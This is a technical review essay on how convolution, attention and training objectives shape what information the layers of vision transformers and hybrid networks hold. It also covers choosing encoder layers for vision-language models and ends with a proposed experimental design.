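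Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) argue in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* that smoothing is not inevitable. They found that tokens become more similar in some existing pre-trained models but not all, and showed that the outcome depends on the value and projection weights. In the four-position row, for example, if the value matrix multiplies the attention output by −0.5 and the skip connection then adds the original row, the result is 3.8, 0.2, 3.8 and 0.2. The measure rises from −0.69 to −0.11, so the same attention weights now sharpen the row. Trained attention therefore often smooths, but how strongly it does so in any particular hybrid has to be measured.

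### From "low frequency" to "shape"

Park and Kim also say that low frequencies correspond to shape and high frequencies to texture, which would make attention the operation for shape. This is an inference that the Fourier measurements don't establish.

They support it with a noise test, in which they added random noise confined to a narrow band of frequencies to the images. Low-frequency noise hurt the ViT, while high-frequency noise hurt the ResNet. This is decent evidence that the two networks rely on different frequencies in the image. But frequency doesn't correspond directly to level of information, because low frequencies also carry the colour and brightness of large areas, which are low-level, and a sharp outline contains high frequencies. The test also compares whole networks, so it can't show what any particular layer does.

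A more basic problem is that frequency in a layer's grid differs from frequency in the image. On a 14 × 14 grid over a 224-pixel image, the fastest possible variation repeats every 32 pixels. Finer patterns can be represented only in the channel values. Suppose one channel responds strongly wherever the image contains thin green streaks. Over a lawn, this channel is nearly constant, so it counts as low frequency and smoothing the grid would hardly affect it, even though it represents fine texture.

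The theory doesn't support the step to shape either. Wang and colleagues count everything except the average over all tokens as high frequency. Repeated smoothing in their sense would erase a dog's outline along with its fur and leave only one value per channel for the whole image. Detail can also remain readable at a lower amplitude. A linear probe could still recover the original 6 and 2 exactly from the row of 4.4 and 3.6.

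### Where to put the attention

Park and Kim built a hybrid, AlterNet, to test their account. They replaced convolutional blocks in a ResNet-50 with attention blocks, working backwards from the end of the network. Whenever adding another attention block did not help, they moved to the end of an earlier stage. The version for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, used attention over windows of 4 × 4 positions.

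On CIFAR-100, attention in the last stage clearly improved accuracy. One attention block at the end of stage 2 also helped, but two or more in stage 3 reduced accuracy. The final CIFAR-100 version had four attention blocks and beat purely convolutional networks, which usually do better than ViTs on datasets this small. A version with six attention blocks was about as accurate as Swin on ImageNet. Park and Kim use more attention for ImageNet because they find larger datasets make up for attention's weaknesses in training.

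These results support putting attention at the ends of stages rather than only at the end of the network. In AlterNet, information passes through attention in stage 2 and then through more convolution in stage 3. Attention would be unlikely to help so early if it were useful only for objects and relations.

Park and Kim also trained ViTs on CIFAR-100 with attention restricted to a neighbourhood around each position. A 5 × 5 neighbourhood gave lower error than attention over the full 8 × 8 grid, on both the training and the test images. They conclude that attention helps mainly because its weights depend on the image. Their result is a good reason to doubt that it helps mainly by relating distant objects, at least for classifying small images.

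Dai and colleagues compared whole stages when they designed CoAtNet. After a small convolutional opening, a network had four stages, either convolutional (C) or transformer (T), so C-C-T-T has two of each. In one network all four stages were convolutional, and in three others the last one, two or three stages used transformer blocks instead. A fifth network, in the style of a ViT, cut the image into patches and had no stages. All five had a similar size and cost. Dai and colleagues trained them on ImageNet's 1.3 million images to see how well they generalise, and on more than 300 million images to see how much they can learn when data is plentiful. The rankings were:

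- Generalisation: C-C-C-C ≈ C-C-C-T ≥ C-C-T-T > C-T-T-T ≫ ViT-style
- Capacity: C-C-T-T ≈ C-T-T-T > ViT-style > C-C-C-T > C-C-C-C

C-C-T-T did well on both. It and C-T-T-T scored almost the same after training on the larger dataset (34.40% and 34.36%), but after further training on ImageNet, C-C-T-T reached 82.39% and C-T-T-T 81.78%. With 384-pixel images, the scores were closer, at 84.23% and 84.02%.

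The number of blocks in each stage mattered about as much. A CoAtNet with six convolutional blocks in the second of these stages and 14 transformer blocks in the third reached 84.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 83.4% with two convolutional and 18 transformer blocks, and 84.0% with eight and 12.

Dai and colleagues found that attention in the second stage brought no gain in capacity, and infer that convolution can be as capable as attention for low-level processing. This inference is reasonable if the second stage does low-level processing, but they assumed that without measuring it. They also required convolutional stages to come first, so they never compared C-C-T-T with T-T-C-C. Their experiment shows how many of the later stages should use attention, given that convolution comes first.

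That requirement is partly due to the amount of computation attention needs on large grids. On a 224-pixel image, the second stage has a 28 × 28 grid, so each attention head would compute 614,656 weights. On the third stage's 14 × 14 grid, it computes 38,416, a sixteenth as many. Dai and colleagues ruled out attention in the first stage because the grid was too large. A designer could therefore put attention late to save computation, whatever kind of information the early layers hold.

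### Five convolutions instead of one matrix

Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, made a much smaller change. They replaced a ViT's patch projection, the single matrix multiplication that makes its tokens, with a stem of five to seven convolutions that ends on the same 14 × 14 grid. They then removed one transformer block to keep the amount of computation about the same. Their network closest to ViT-B has 11 blocks instead of 12 and uses 17.7 billion operations per image instead of 17.5 billion.

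ImageNet accuracy rose by about one to two percentage points across networks ranging from 1 to 36 billion operations. The new networks also learned faster, were less sensitive to the learning rate, and trained well with either of two common optimisers, whereas the original ViTs lost a lot of accuracy with one of them.

Xiao and colleagues interpret the result mainly as easier training. They note that Chen and colleagues had earlier found that ViTs trained without labels were more stable when the patch projection stayed frozen at its random starting weights. A frozen random projection hasn't learned to detect edges, so at least some of the instability seems to come from how this layer trains.

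*Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) attributes the benefit of a convolutional stem more specifically to its scaled ReLU, which rescales values and then sets negative ones to zero. It argues that this structure stabilises training and makes the tokens more diverse. More diverse tokens might carry more low-level detail, but they could also just be easier for attention to tell apart. A probe for edge orientation, trained on the tokens of both kinds of network, would help decide between these explanations.

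### The advantage that shrank with size

If convolution supplied low-level information that attention couldn't extract, hybrids should beat pure ViTs at every size. The scaling study by Dosovitskiy and colleagues is the clearest test of this, because each hybrid had a pure counterpart with the same transformer size and the same training setup. These are the ImageNet accuracies after pre-training on about 300 million images:

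| Transformer part | Pure ViT | Hybrid | Gain in points | Pre-training compute, pure and hybrid (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 80.73% | 84.90% | 4.17 | 55 and 106 |
| B/16 | 84.15% | 85.58% | 1.43 | 224 and 274 |
| L/32 | 84.37% | 85.68% | 1.31 | 196 and 246 |
| L/16 | 86.30% | 86.60% | 0.30 | 783 and 859 |
| L/16, trained twice as long | 87.12% | 87.12% | 0.00 | 1,567 and 1,668 |

The smallest hybrid used nearly twice the compute of its pure counterpart, which exaggerates its gain. But it also beat the pure ViT-B/16, which used twice as much compute as the hybrid, so small hybrids do have an advantage. Accuracy approaching its ceiling doesn't fully explain why the gains shrink, because the hybrid made 22% fewer errors than the pure network at B/32 but only 2% fewer at L/16.

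Dosovitskiy and colleagues were somewhat surprised because they thought convolution might help at any size. Most likely, a large ViT with enough training images learns to do what the convolutions would have done. Patch size may also contribute. A 32 × 32 colour patch contains 3,072 numbers, which ViT-B/32 reduces to 768 with one matrix, so it must discard detail before block 1. A 16 × 16 patch contains 768 numbers, so ViT-B/16 could keep them all. The Base-size hybrids also end up with 768 numbers per token, but they have many layers to select what to keep.

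Xiao and colleagues read the same study differently. They say the older hybrid shows no improvement over the ordinary ViT, and suspect that its convolutional part is too deep and does too much of the processing. The table supports the first claim only for the largest networks. The suspicion can't be tested with it, because every hybrid in the table has a convolutional part of about the same depth.

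The advantage may also persist at larger scales in other designs. CoAtNet-6 matched the 90.45% ImageNet accuracy of ViT-G/14, a very large pure transformer, using 1,521 billion operations per image instead of 5,160 billion. However, besides using convolutions, CoAtNet also differs from a ViT by shrinking the grid between stages and adding a learned number for each offset to the attention scores. In a smaller CoAtNet, adding these numbers alone raised accuracy from 83.8% to 84.1%.

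### Why accuracy is weak evidence about levels

One order of layers could give better results because it makes training easier, as in the stem experiments, because it uses computation better, as in CoAtNet, or because of the change in resolution. Park and Kim found that PiT, a transformer that shrinks its grid between stages, had an error of 24.1% on CIFAR-100, 1.9 points higher than their ResNet. A larger ViT with a single grid size had an error of 30.4%. Park and Kim attribute most of the ResNet's advantage over the ViT to its stages and less to convolution itself.

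In all these cases, accuracy could improve without any change in which layers hold edges, parts or categories. This information could also move to different layers without changing accuracy, as long as it still reached the classifier. The equal accuracy of the pure and hybrid L/16 networks therefore does not show that their sixth blocks hold the same information.

A direct experiment would train C-C-T-T and T-T-C-C at the same grid sizes, then fit the same probes after each stage. Attention on the larger grids could use windows to keep the computation manageable. If edges and parts were readable at the same stages in both networks, depth or grid size would be determining the level of information, and the choice between convolution and attention would matter less. If parts appeared a stage earlier in one network over several training runs, that would be evidence that convolution and attention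 specialise in different levels.

### A measurement inside CLIP's ResNet

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) comes closest to a direct measurement. CLIP's ResNet is an extreme hybrid, with a full convolutional network followed by a single attention layer that replaces the usual averaging over positions. The class token starts as the average of the image tokens, and the network outputs only that token after the attention.

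Because nothing non-linear follows, the output is an exact sum over channels (which the paper calls neurons) and attention heads:

output = Σₙ Σₕ (Σᵢ aᵢʰ zᵢₙ) wₙʰ

Here zᵢₙ is the activation of neuron n at position i, aᵢʰ is the attention weight of head h at that position, and wₙʰ is a fixed vector for that neuron and head. If a neuron has an activation of 3 at a butterfly's position and 0 elsewhere, and a head's attention weight there is 0.2, the pair adds 0.6 times its vector to the output. CLIP puts images and captions in the same space, so Bu and Gandelsman could compare each vector with words.

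They report that a single direction per pair preserves the network's full ImageNet accuracy of 70.7%. The formula already implies this, because each pair has only one fixed vector. The result for whole neurons is more informative. Describing each neuron's contribution with one direction lowered accuracy to 66.9%, and using four directions raised it to 70.0%. The heads therefore pass on the same neuron's activity in different ways.

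Bu and Gandelsman then kept the largest 20% of pairs and replaced the contributions of the rest with their averages, which reduced accuracy by only about 5%. The photographs that activated the pairs most suggest that the pairs respond to fairly specific content. For example, one neuron responded most to butterflies, and its pairing with head 21 responded most to clothing with butterflies on it. Many pairs still responded to several unrelated things.

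This is good evidence that the convolutional part of one hybrid can represent object categories before any attention. It contradicts the simple rule that convolution handles low-level information and attention handles high-level information. It doesn't show that edges and colours have disappeared by then, because the labels came from 30,000 common English words, which describe butterflies much better than they describe edge angles. The ablation ranked pairs by the size of their contribution, so it tested how many pairs matter, not whether their labels are right.

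The method is also limited to the last convolutional block. Earlier blocks apply a non-linear step after each skip addition, so their contributions don't simply add up to the output. R50+ViT-B/16 also has twelve transformer blocks after its convolutions, so training puts less pressure on its ResNet to produce features that are ready for classification.

### What still rests on other networks

There seems to be no comparable layer-by-layer study of the hybrids CoAtNet, MobileViT, MaxViT or FastViT, although one may well exist. Measurements on other hybrids cover attention distance, layer similarity, attribution and overall sensitivity to shape, but none tracks low-, mid- and high-level properties through the layers of a single hybrid.

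Newer designs often assume that early convolutions extract low-level features. Qian (2025) says that cutting an image straight into patches may lose texture and edges, so *ECViT* starts with two convolutional layers to extract low-level features. Qian compares the finished network with others by accuracy, size and computation, but these comparisons can't show what the two layers extract. ECViT also has convolutions inside every transformer block, so convolution continues after attention begins.

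Several claims about the transformer part of a hybrid thus rest on evidence from pure transformers. These include the claims that attention has a smoothing effect, that the blocks shift gradually from textures to objects, that objects are compared around the middle of the network, and that colour survives to the end. The depth of the shift is also uncertain. Zhu and Cangelosi saw structured groupings in layers 3–4 of a pure ViT and suggest that ViTs reach whole-image content earlier than convolutional networks do. In a hybrid, the convolutions may already have done part of this processing before block 1.

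The table lists what each point in R50+ViT-B/16 most likely contains, based on this evidence. "Strength" is how well the evidence supports the entry for this particular network, so a solid finding about pure ViTs can still count as weak. A probe could probably read the listed information at each point, but information from other levels may also be present.

| Recording point | Likely content | Kind of evidence | Strength |
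|---|---|---|---|
| Opening convolution | Colour, brightness and edges | Pictures of learned features in convolutional networks; the layer sees only 7 pixels across | Moderate to strong |
| Stage 1 | Edges, colour and simple texture | The same kinds of picture; neuron labels in a ResNet-50 | Moderate |
| Stage 2 | Texture, curves and small parts | The same kinds of picture and label | Moderate |
| Stage 3 | Object parts and some categories | Neuron labels in a ResNet-50; Bu and Gandelsman's results for a deeper convolutional part | Weak to moderate |
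| Tokens entering block 1 | Linear mixtures of stage 3's channels, plus position | Follows from the architecture | Strong |
| Blocks 1–4, image tokens | Parts and categories, with more context from other positions | Layer similarity between pure networks, from Raghu and colleagues; attention distance in a larger hybrid | Weak |
| Blocks 5–8, image tokens | Categories and some comparisons between objects, if the task needs them | Probes and interventions in pure ViTs | Weak |
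| Blocks 9–12, image tokens | Categories mixed across positions, with colour and texture still readable | Probes and image reconstruction in pure transformers | Weak to moderate |
| Class token after block 12 | The category that the network outputs | Follows from the architecture, since the classifier reads only this token | Strong |

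## How training data and training objective move the levels

Much of the evidence for this layer-by-layer account comes from networks trained to classify labelled photographs. R50+ViT-B/16 was trained the same way, but the same architecture trained on another task or on fewer images might hold different information at the same depth.

Four kinds of training are common:

- Supervised training teaches a network to predict a label that people have given each image, such as "dog".
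- Contrastive training teaches it to give similar vectors to two altered versions of one image, such as two crops, and different vectors to other images.
- Image-text training, as in CLIP, does the same with images and their captions.
- Masked reconstruction hides parts of an image and teaches the network to fill them in.

The training task affects what information the last layers must keep. A classifier can label an image "dog" correctly after losing the colour of the dog's fur, but a network that fills in missing pixels still needs that colour in its last layers.

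### Which images are neighbours

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) tested whether this difference appears inside trained networks. They measured three low-level properties of 2,000 photographs: the share of pixels that lie on an edge, the balance of red and blue, and how much the changes in brightness vary across the image. For each property they took the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images, which gave nine groups and 900 images.

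They then found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a layer and counted how many shared at least one group with it. If the images were arranged at random, the share would be 15.2%, which is more than one in nine because some images belong to several groups.

In an early layer, the share was above 48% in all four networks. After that, they diverged:

| Network | Type | Training | Weights | Low-level neighbours in late layers |
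|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | Labels | 304 million | Much fewer |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | Labels | 350 million | Much fewer |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | Matching a teacher network, without labels | 1,136 million | Still many |
| iGPT | Transformer | Predicting the next pixel | 1,362 million | Still many |

In iGPT the share rose to 51% in the middle layers, then dipped slightly. Colour strongly influenced the neighbours in every network, most of all in iGPT.

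Mahaut and Baroni tested for high-level information using photographs that several people had named. They measured how many names each of 50 images shared with its neighbours. This overlap grew with depth in the ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2. In iGPT it was low throughout and highest in the middle layers. DINOv2's late layers therefore group images both by what they show and by how they look, so high-level information can increase without displacing low-level information.

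Mahaut and Baroni conclude that the classifiers discard low-level information in their final layers. The neighbour counts don't quite show that, because colour could stop dominating a layer and still be decodable from it.

The comparison suggests that the objective matters more than the architecture for retaining low-level neighbours. The ViT and ConvNeXt, which have different architectures but the same objective, both lost them. DINOv2 is a transformer like the ViT but was trained with a different objective, and it kept them. However, DINOv2 also has nearly four times as many weights and learned from different images. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that its wide layers may simply have room for both kinds of information.

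They also compared layers directly, using a measure called information imbalance. It takes each image's nearest neighbour in layer A and looks up how close a neighbour that image is in layer B:

Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

With N = 10,000 images, an average rank of 2,000 gives 0.4, and random ranks give about 1. Unlike CKA, this measure depends on which layer is used to predict the other. An early iGPT layer barely predicted neighbours in DINOv2's layer 35 (0.92), while a late DINOv2 layer predicted neighbours in every iGPT layer fairly well (0.6 or lower). This fits the idea that DINOv2's late layers hold extra information, some of it low-level.

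The same measure jumped up and down between neighbouring layers of the supervised ConvNeXt but changed smoothly in the transformers. Training, rather than convolution, seems to explain part of this difference, because two ConvNeXts trained without labels changed more smoothly than the supervised ones, though less smoothly than the transformers. One of these two label-free networks comes in the same three sizes as supervised ConvNeXts. Counting low-level neighbours in each same-size pair would separate the effect of the objective from the effects of architecture and size, although the training images would still differ.

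None of these networks is a hybrid, and the tests used only one trained copy of each. Mahaut and Baroni repeated their information imbalance measurements on new samples of images, but that doesn't show how much the results would change if a network were trained again.

### More images, different layers

Raghu and colleagues trained the large transformers ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 either on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million labelled images, or only on ImageNet's 1.3 million. The ImageNet-only versions have no local heads in their early layers, as mentioned under attention distance.

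Their middle layers differed too. Raghu and colleagues fitted linear probes for ImageNet categories, using ten labelled images per category. In the middle layers, the networks trained on JFT-300M scored about 30 percentage points higher, even though the other networks had been trained only on these categories. Two ViTs with the same layers can therefore differ in how well a linear probe reads categories from the middle of the network.

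They also trained ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 on parts of JFT-300M and used CKA to compare each block with the same block after training on the full set. With 3% of the images, the lower blocks were already very similar to their full-data versions. The higher blocks needed much more data, especially in the larger network. This is consistent with the missing local heads, because 3% of JFT-300M is about 9 million images, seven times as many as in ImageNet.

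A ViT can learn local attention even from a small dataset. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022) found local heads in the lower layers of DeiT, a Base-size ViT trained on ImageNet alone. DeiT is smaller than ViT-L and ViT-H, and its training uses heavily altered copies of the images to make up for the small dataset. Either difference could explain why it learned to attend locally.

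A hybrid's convolution filters cover only neighbouring positions from the start, so it doesn't have to learn locality. If Raghu and colleagues' results carry over, the early part of R50+ViT-B/16 should depend less on the amount of data than the early blocks of a pure ViT do. The hybrid's last blocks have no built-in locality and should still need a lot of data.

Nobody seems to have measured how the amount of training data affects the layers of a hybrid. One could train a hybrid and a pure ViT-B/16 on 3%, 10% and 100% of the same images, then compare each layer with its full-data version. Probes for low-level properties would show whether the levels of information move too.

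### Six ways to train the same transformer

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer et al.) compares six versions of ViT-B/16. One was trained with labels, one with captions (CLIP), two with contrastive or similar objectives (DINO and MoCo v3), and two with masked reconstruction (MAE and BEiT). All six have the same twelve-block architecture, so any differences between them must come from training.

In the last blocks, the first four networks had only global attention heads, while MAE and BEiT kept a mixture of short and long attention distances. This makes sense because filling in a missing patch often requires detail from the patches around it.

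The training also changed which block was most useful. Walmer and colleagues tested every block on four tasks without further training:

| Training | Best block for ImageNet categories | For finding the same building | For following objects through a video | For matching points on similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| CLIP | 12 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| DINO | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
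| MoCo v3 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| MAE | 12 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| BEiT | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

BEiT peaks early for categories because it has no separate decoder, so its last blocks fill in the missing patches during training. MAE uses a separate decoder for this, which researchers discard after training. Block 12, the last block in both networks, therefore has a different function in each.

Walmer and colleagues also averaged the tokens over each marked object part, clustered the averages, and checked how well the clusters matched the part labels. The match was best around blocks 9 to 11 in most of the networks, but BEiT peaked earlier. Whole objects followed much the same pattern. *LSA-PAST* places object structure in blocks 5 to 8, so these results are evidence against a special role for the middle blocks, at least if that role means that parts dominate there.

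Training had little effect on how early attention picked out the main objects. By blocks 3 to 6 in all six networks, the attention of each block's best head matched the objects' outlines about as well as it ever would, possibly because separating an object from its background is useful for almost any task. In the label-trained network and CLIP, the match then got worse as attention settled into scattered patterns with no obvious relation to the image. Their features kept improving in the same blocks, so a block can still be doing useful work when its attention map looks meaningless.

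The six networks also trained on different images, and CLIP trained on far more than DINO or MAE, so the differences between the rows can't be attributed to the objective alone.

Xie and colleagues found that every layer of a ViT-B trained with SimMIM, a masked reconstruction method, had both local and global attention heads. The same was true of Swin-B, a staged transformer, so having stages doesn't cancel the effect of the objective.

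The similarity maps also changed. The CKA between any two layers was about 0.9 to 1.0 in the SimMIM network, but ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0 in the supervised one. MoCo v3 had attention distances like those of the supervised network but a CKA map like SimMIM's, so neither measurement can replace the other.

Xie and colleagues tested whether layers with such similar activations are interchangeable by loading the trained layers in a random order and then fine-tuning the network. On a test of locating people's joints, shuffling the layers lowered the score from 75.5 to 75.2 after masked reconstruction and from 75.8 to 74.9 after supervised training. The drop was smaller after masked reconstruction, as expected, but the difference is slight. Both networks recovered surprisingly well, which suggests that fine-tuning can give many layers new roles.

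### Useful features before the output

The comparisons so far changed several things at once. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) changed the training recipe one step at a time, while keeping the architecture, the image-text objective and the set of 2.3 billion captioned images mostly fixed.

Their largest network has about 2 billion weights. When they froze it and tested each layer, the best features for most tasks lay before the output, in a layer that varied by task. Some intermediate layers came close to DINOv2 on tasks such as depth estimation, and some came close to AIMv2, a network trained to write captions, on answering questions about images. Performance then usually dropped quickly towards the output, though less for tasks that resembled the training task.

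To find out why, they returned to a smaller network, ViT-L/14, and measured how well its layers supported object detection after each change to the training recipe. Together, the changes raised the best layer's average precision, the standard detection score, by almost 10 points. The first change was to start with small images and increase their size during training, and the later changes hardly improved the last layer.

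This change also moved the best layer deeper into the network. Bolya and colleagues suggest that a ViT otherwise uses a few fixed tokens to store information about the whole image, and that a constantly changing grid makes this harder. Later, using an attention block to combine the tokens into the final vector also moved the best layer deeper. In the finished ViT-L/14, roughly the last six of 24 layers seemed to work as a decoder, turning general features into the vector that the network compares with captions.

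This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated public networks, but it has limits. Bolya and colleagues tested only every second layer in this experiment, so a small shift could be due to sampling. The added attention block also changes the architecture slightly. Detection requires both finding an object and naming it, so the best layer for detection doesn't show where any one level of information lies.

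Further training moved the large network's useful intermediate features, previously most available well before the last layer, to the last layer itself, without changing the number of layers. For tasks that need precise positions, this training mostly taught the network to reproduce its own earlier features.

A hybrid could also have a decoder of this kind. If parts or relations were harder to read from the last blocks of R50+ViT-B/16 than from the middle ones, the last blocks might be specialised for predicting the training labels, regardless of what the earlier convolutions did.

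### Choosing a layer for a vision-language model

People who build vision-language models must choose which layers of the vision encoder to pass to the language model. *SPIDER* (2026) picks layers 12 and 24 of CLIP's encoder after looking at which tokens receive the most attention. These tokens are spread evenly in layers 1–6 and form clusters by layer 24. *SPIDER* takes the even spread as a sign of edges, textures and simple shapes. This is weak evidence, since a token's position doesn't show what its vector represents.

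Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Before Answering*, tested two trained models that normally use the second-to-last layer of their image encoder. They gave the language model each layer's output in turn and scored its answers on seven benchmarks. In 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, another layer did better than the default. Depending on the benchmark, the best layer was between 23 and 27 in a 27-layer SigLIP encoder, and between 20 and 23 in a 24-layer CLIP encoder. Both encoders were trained on images and text.

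The count of 13 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the best of more than 20 layers on a given test can't score below the default, and chance alone will usually put one of them slightly ahead. The gains ranged from 0 to 3.3 percentage points, and one of the benchmarks had only 500 questions. In the SigLIP-based model, layer 27 beat the default layer 26 on all five image benchmarks, which is more convincing.

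The early layers were also at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues didn't retrain the projector for each layer. The projector is a small network that translates the encoder's output for the language model. It had learned to translate the default layer, so a poor score for layer 8 might only mean that the projector couldn't use that layer's output. In *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with different choices of layer, which is fairer but takes more compute. According to Liu and colleagues, that work showed that middle or shallower layers can be better for some tasks.

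Liu and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the best layer with little computation. For each layer, they averaged the image tokens within each of 100 unlabelled examples and computed an entropy score, which is high when the resulting vectors spread over many directions. The three layers with the highest scores included the best one on all seven benchmarks for SigLIP but on only two for CLIP. Always choosing the last three layers would have included it on six for SigLIP and three for CLIP, also nine in total, so the score has little advantage over this simple rule so far.

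*TGIF* (2026) feeds all the encoder's layers into the projector, instead of choosing among them, and weights them according to the question. The model can then use different layers for a question about a small detail than for one about the scene.

Some high-level processing in such a model may also happen in the language model rather than the vision encoder. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL diagrams of five labelled shapes connected by arrows, and trained linear probes on single image positions. In the vision encoder, the colour and shape of a chosen node and the number of arrows became easier to decode with depth. Decoding accuracy stayed close to chance for properties of the connection between two chosen nodes, such as its direction. These properties became decodable in the language model, mostly at the words that named the two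 nodes.

The probe had to report the colour of the node marked "A", which requires colour and letter together, so the rise in its colour score doesn't mean that late layers detect colour better. A probe that reads one position at a time could also miss a relation spread over several. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the last layers of every vision network hold relations. If a later part of the system can work out relations when a question requires them, there is less need for the encoder to do so.

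### Making a fair comparison with a hybrid

Suppose a public hybrid trained with labels has few low-level neighbours in its last block, while a public ViT trained by masked reconstruction has many. Convolution might have nothing to do with it. To separate the two causes, one can train both architectures with both objectives, on the same images and for the same number of steps. Here are some invented shares of low-level neighbours after block 11:

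| | Labels | Masked reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure ViT-B/16 | 24% | 46% |
| R50+ViT-B/16 | 27% | 47% |

Changing the objective adds 20 to 22 points, while changing the architecture adds 1 to 3. The top right and bottom left cells differ by 19 points, but comparing only those two would not show how much of the difference comes from the objective and how much from the architecture.

The training recipe also has to match, including image size, image augmentation and how the network pools its tokens, since Bolya and colleagues found that such details can change which layer performs best. The exception is the learning rate. Each architecture may need a different one, so it is fairer to give both the same number of trial runs to find it.

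In a hybrid trained by masked reconstruction, masking tokens after the convolutional part may leave information about the hidden area in neighbouring tokens, because their wide receptive fields can overlap that area. The network could then fill in the gap partly by copying this information. Hiding the pixels before the first convolution prevents this.

Each cell of the table also needs several training runs from different random starting weights. If runs of the same network typically differ by 3 points, chance could explain the architecture effect in the example but not the objective effect. Liu and colleagues used five random seeds, but only to vary which examples they sampled, so their results don't measure variation between training runs.

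Depth is harder to match. Block 6 of the hybrid doesn't correspond to block 6 of a pure ViT, because it comes after a whole sequence of ResNet stages. Raghu and colleagues' comparison of pure networks suggests that equal fractions of depth don't correspond either. It would be better to compare the networks at the first layer where a linear probe identifies 60% of object categories. If the hybrid reached 60% after block 2 and the pure ViT after block 6, those two blocks would be compared.

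If blocks are paired by category accuracy, reporting that they hold equal amounts of category information would be circular, but they can still be compared on colour, edge orientation or object parts. If colour were easier to read from the hybrid's block 2 than from the ViT's block 6, both across training runs and at other thresholds such as 50% and 70%, the convolutional part would be a plausible cause.
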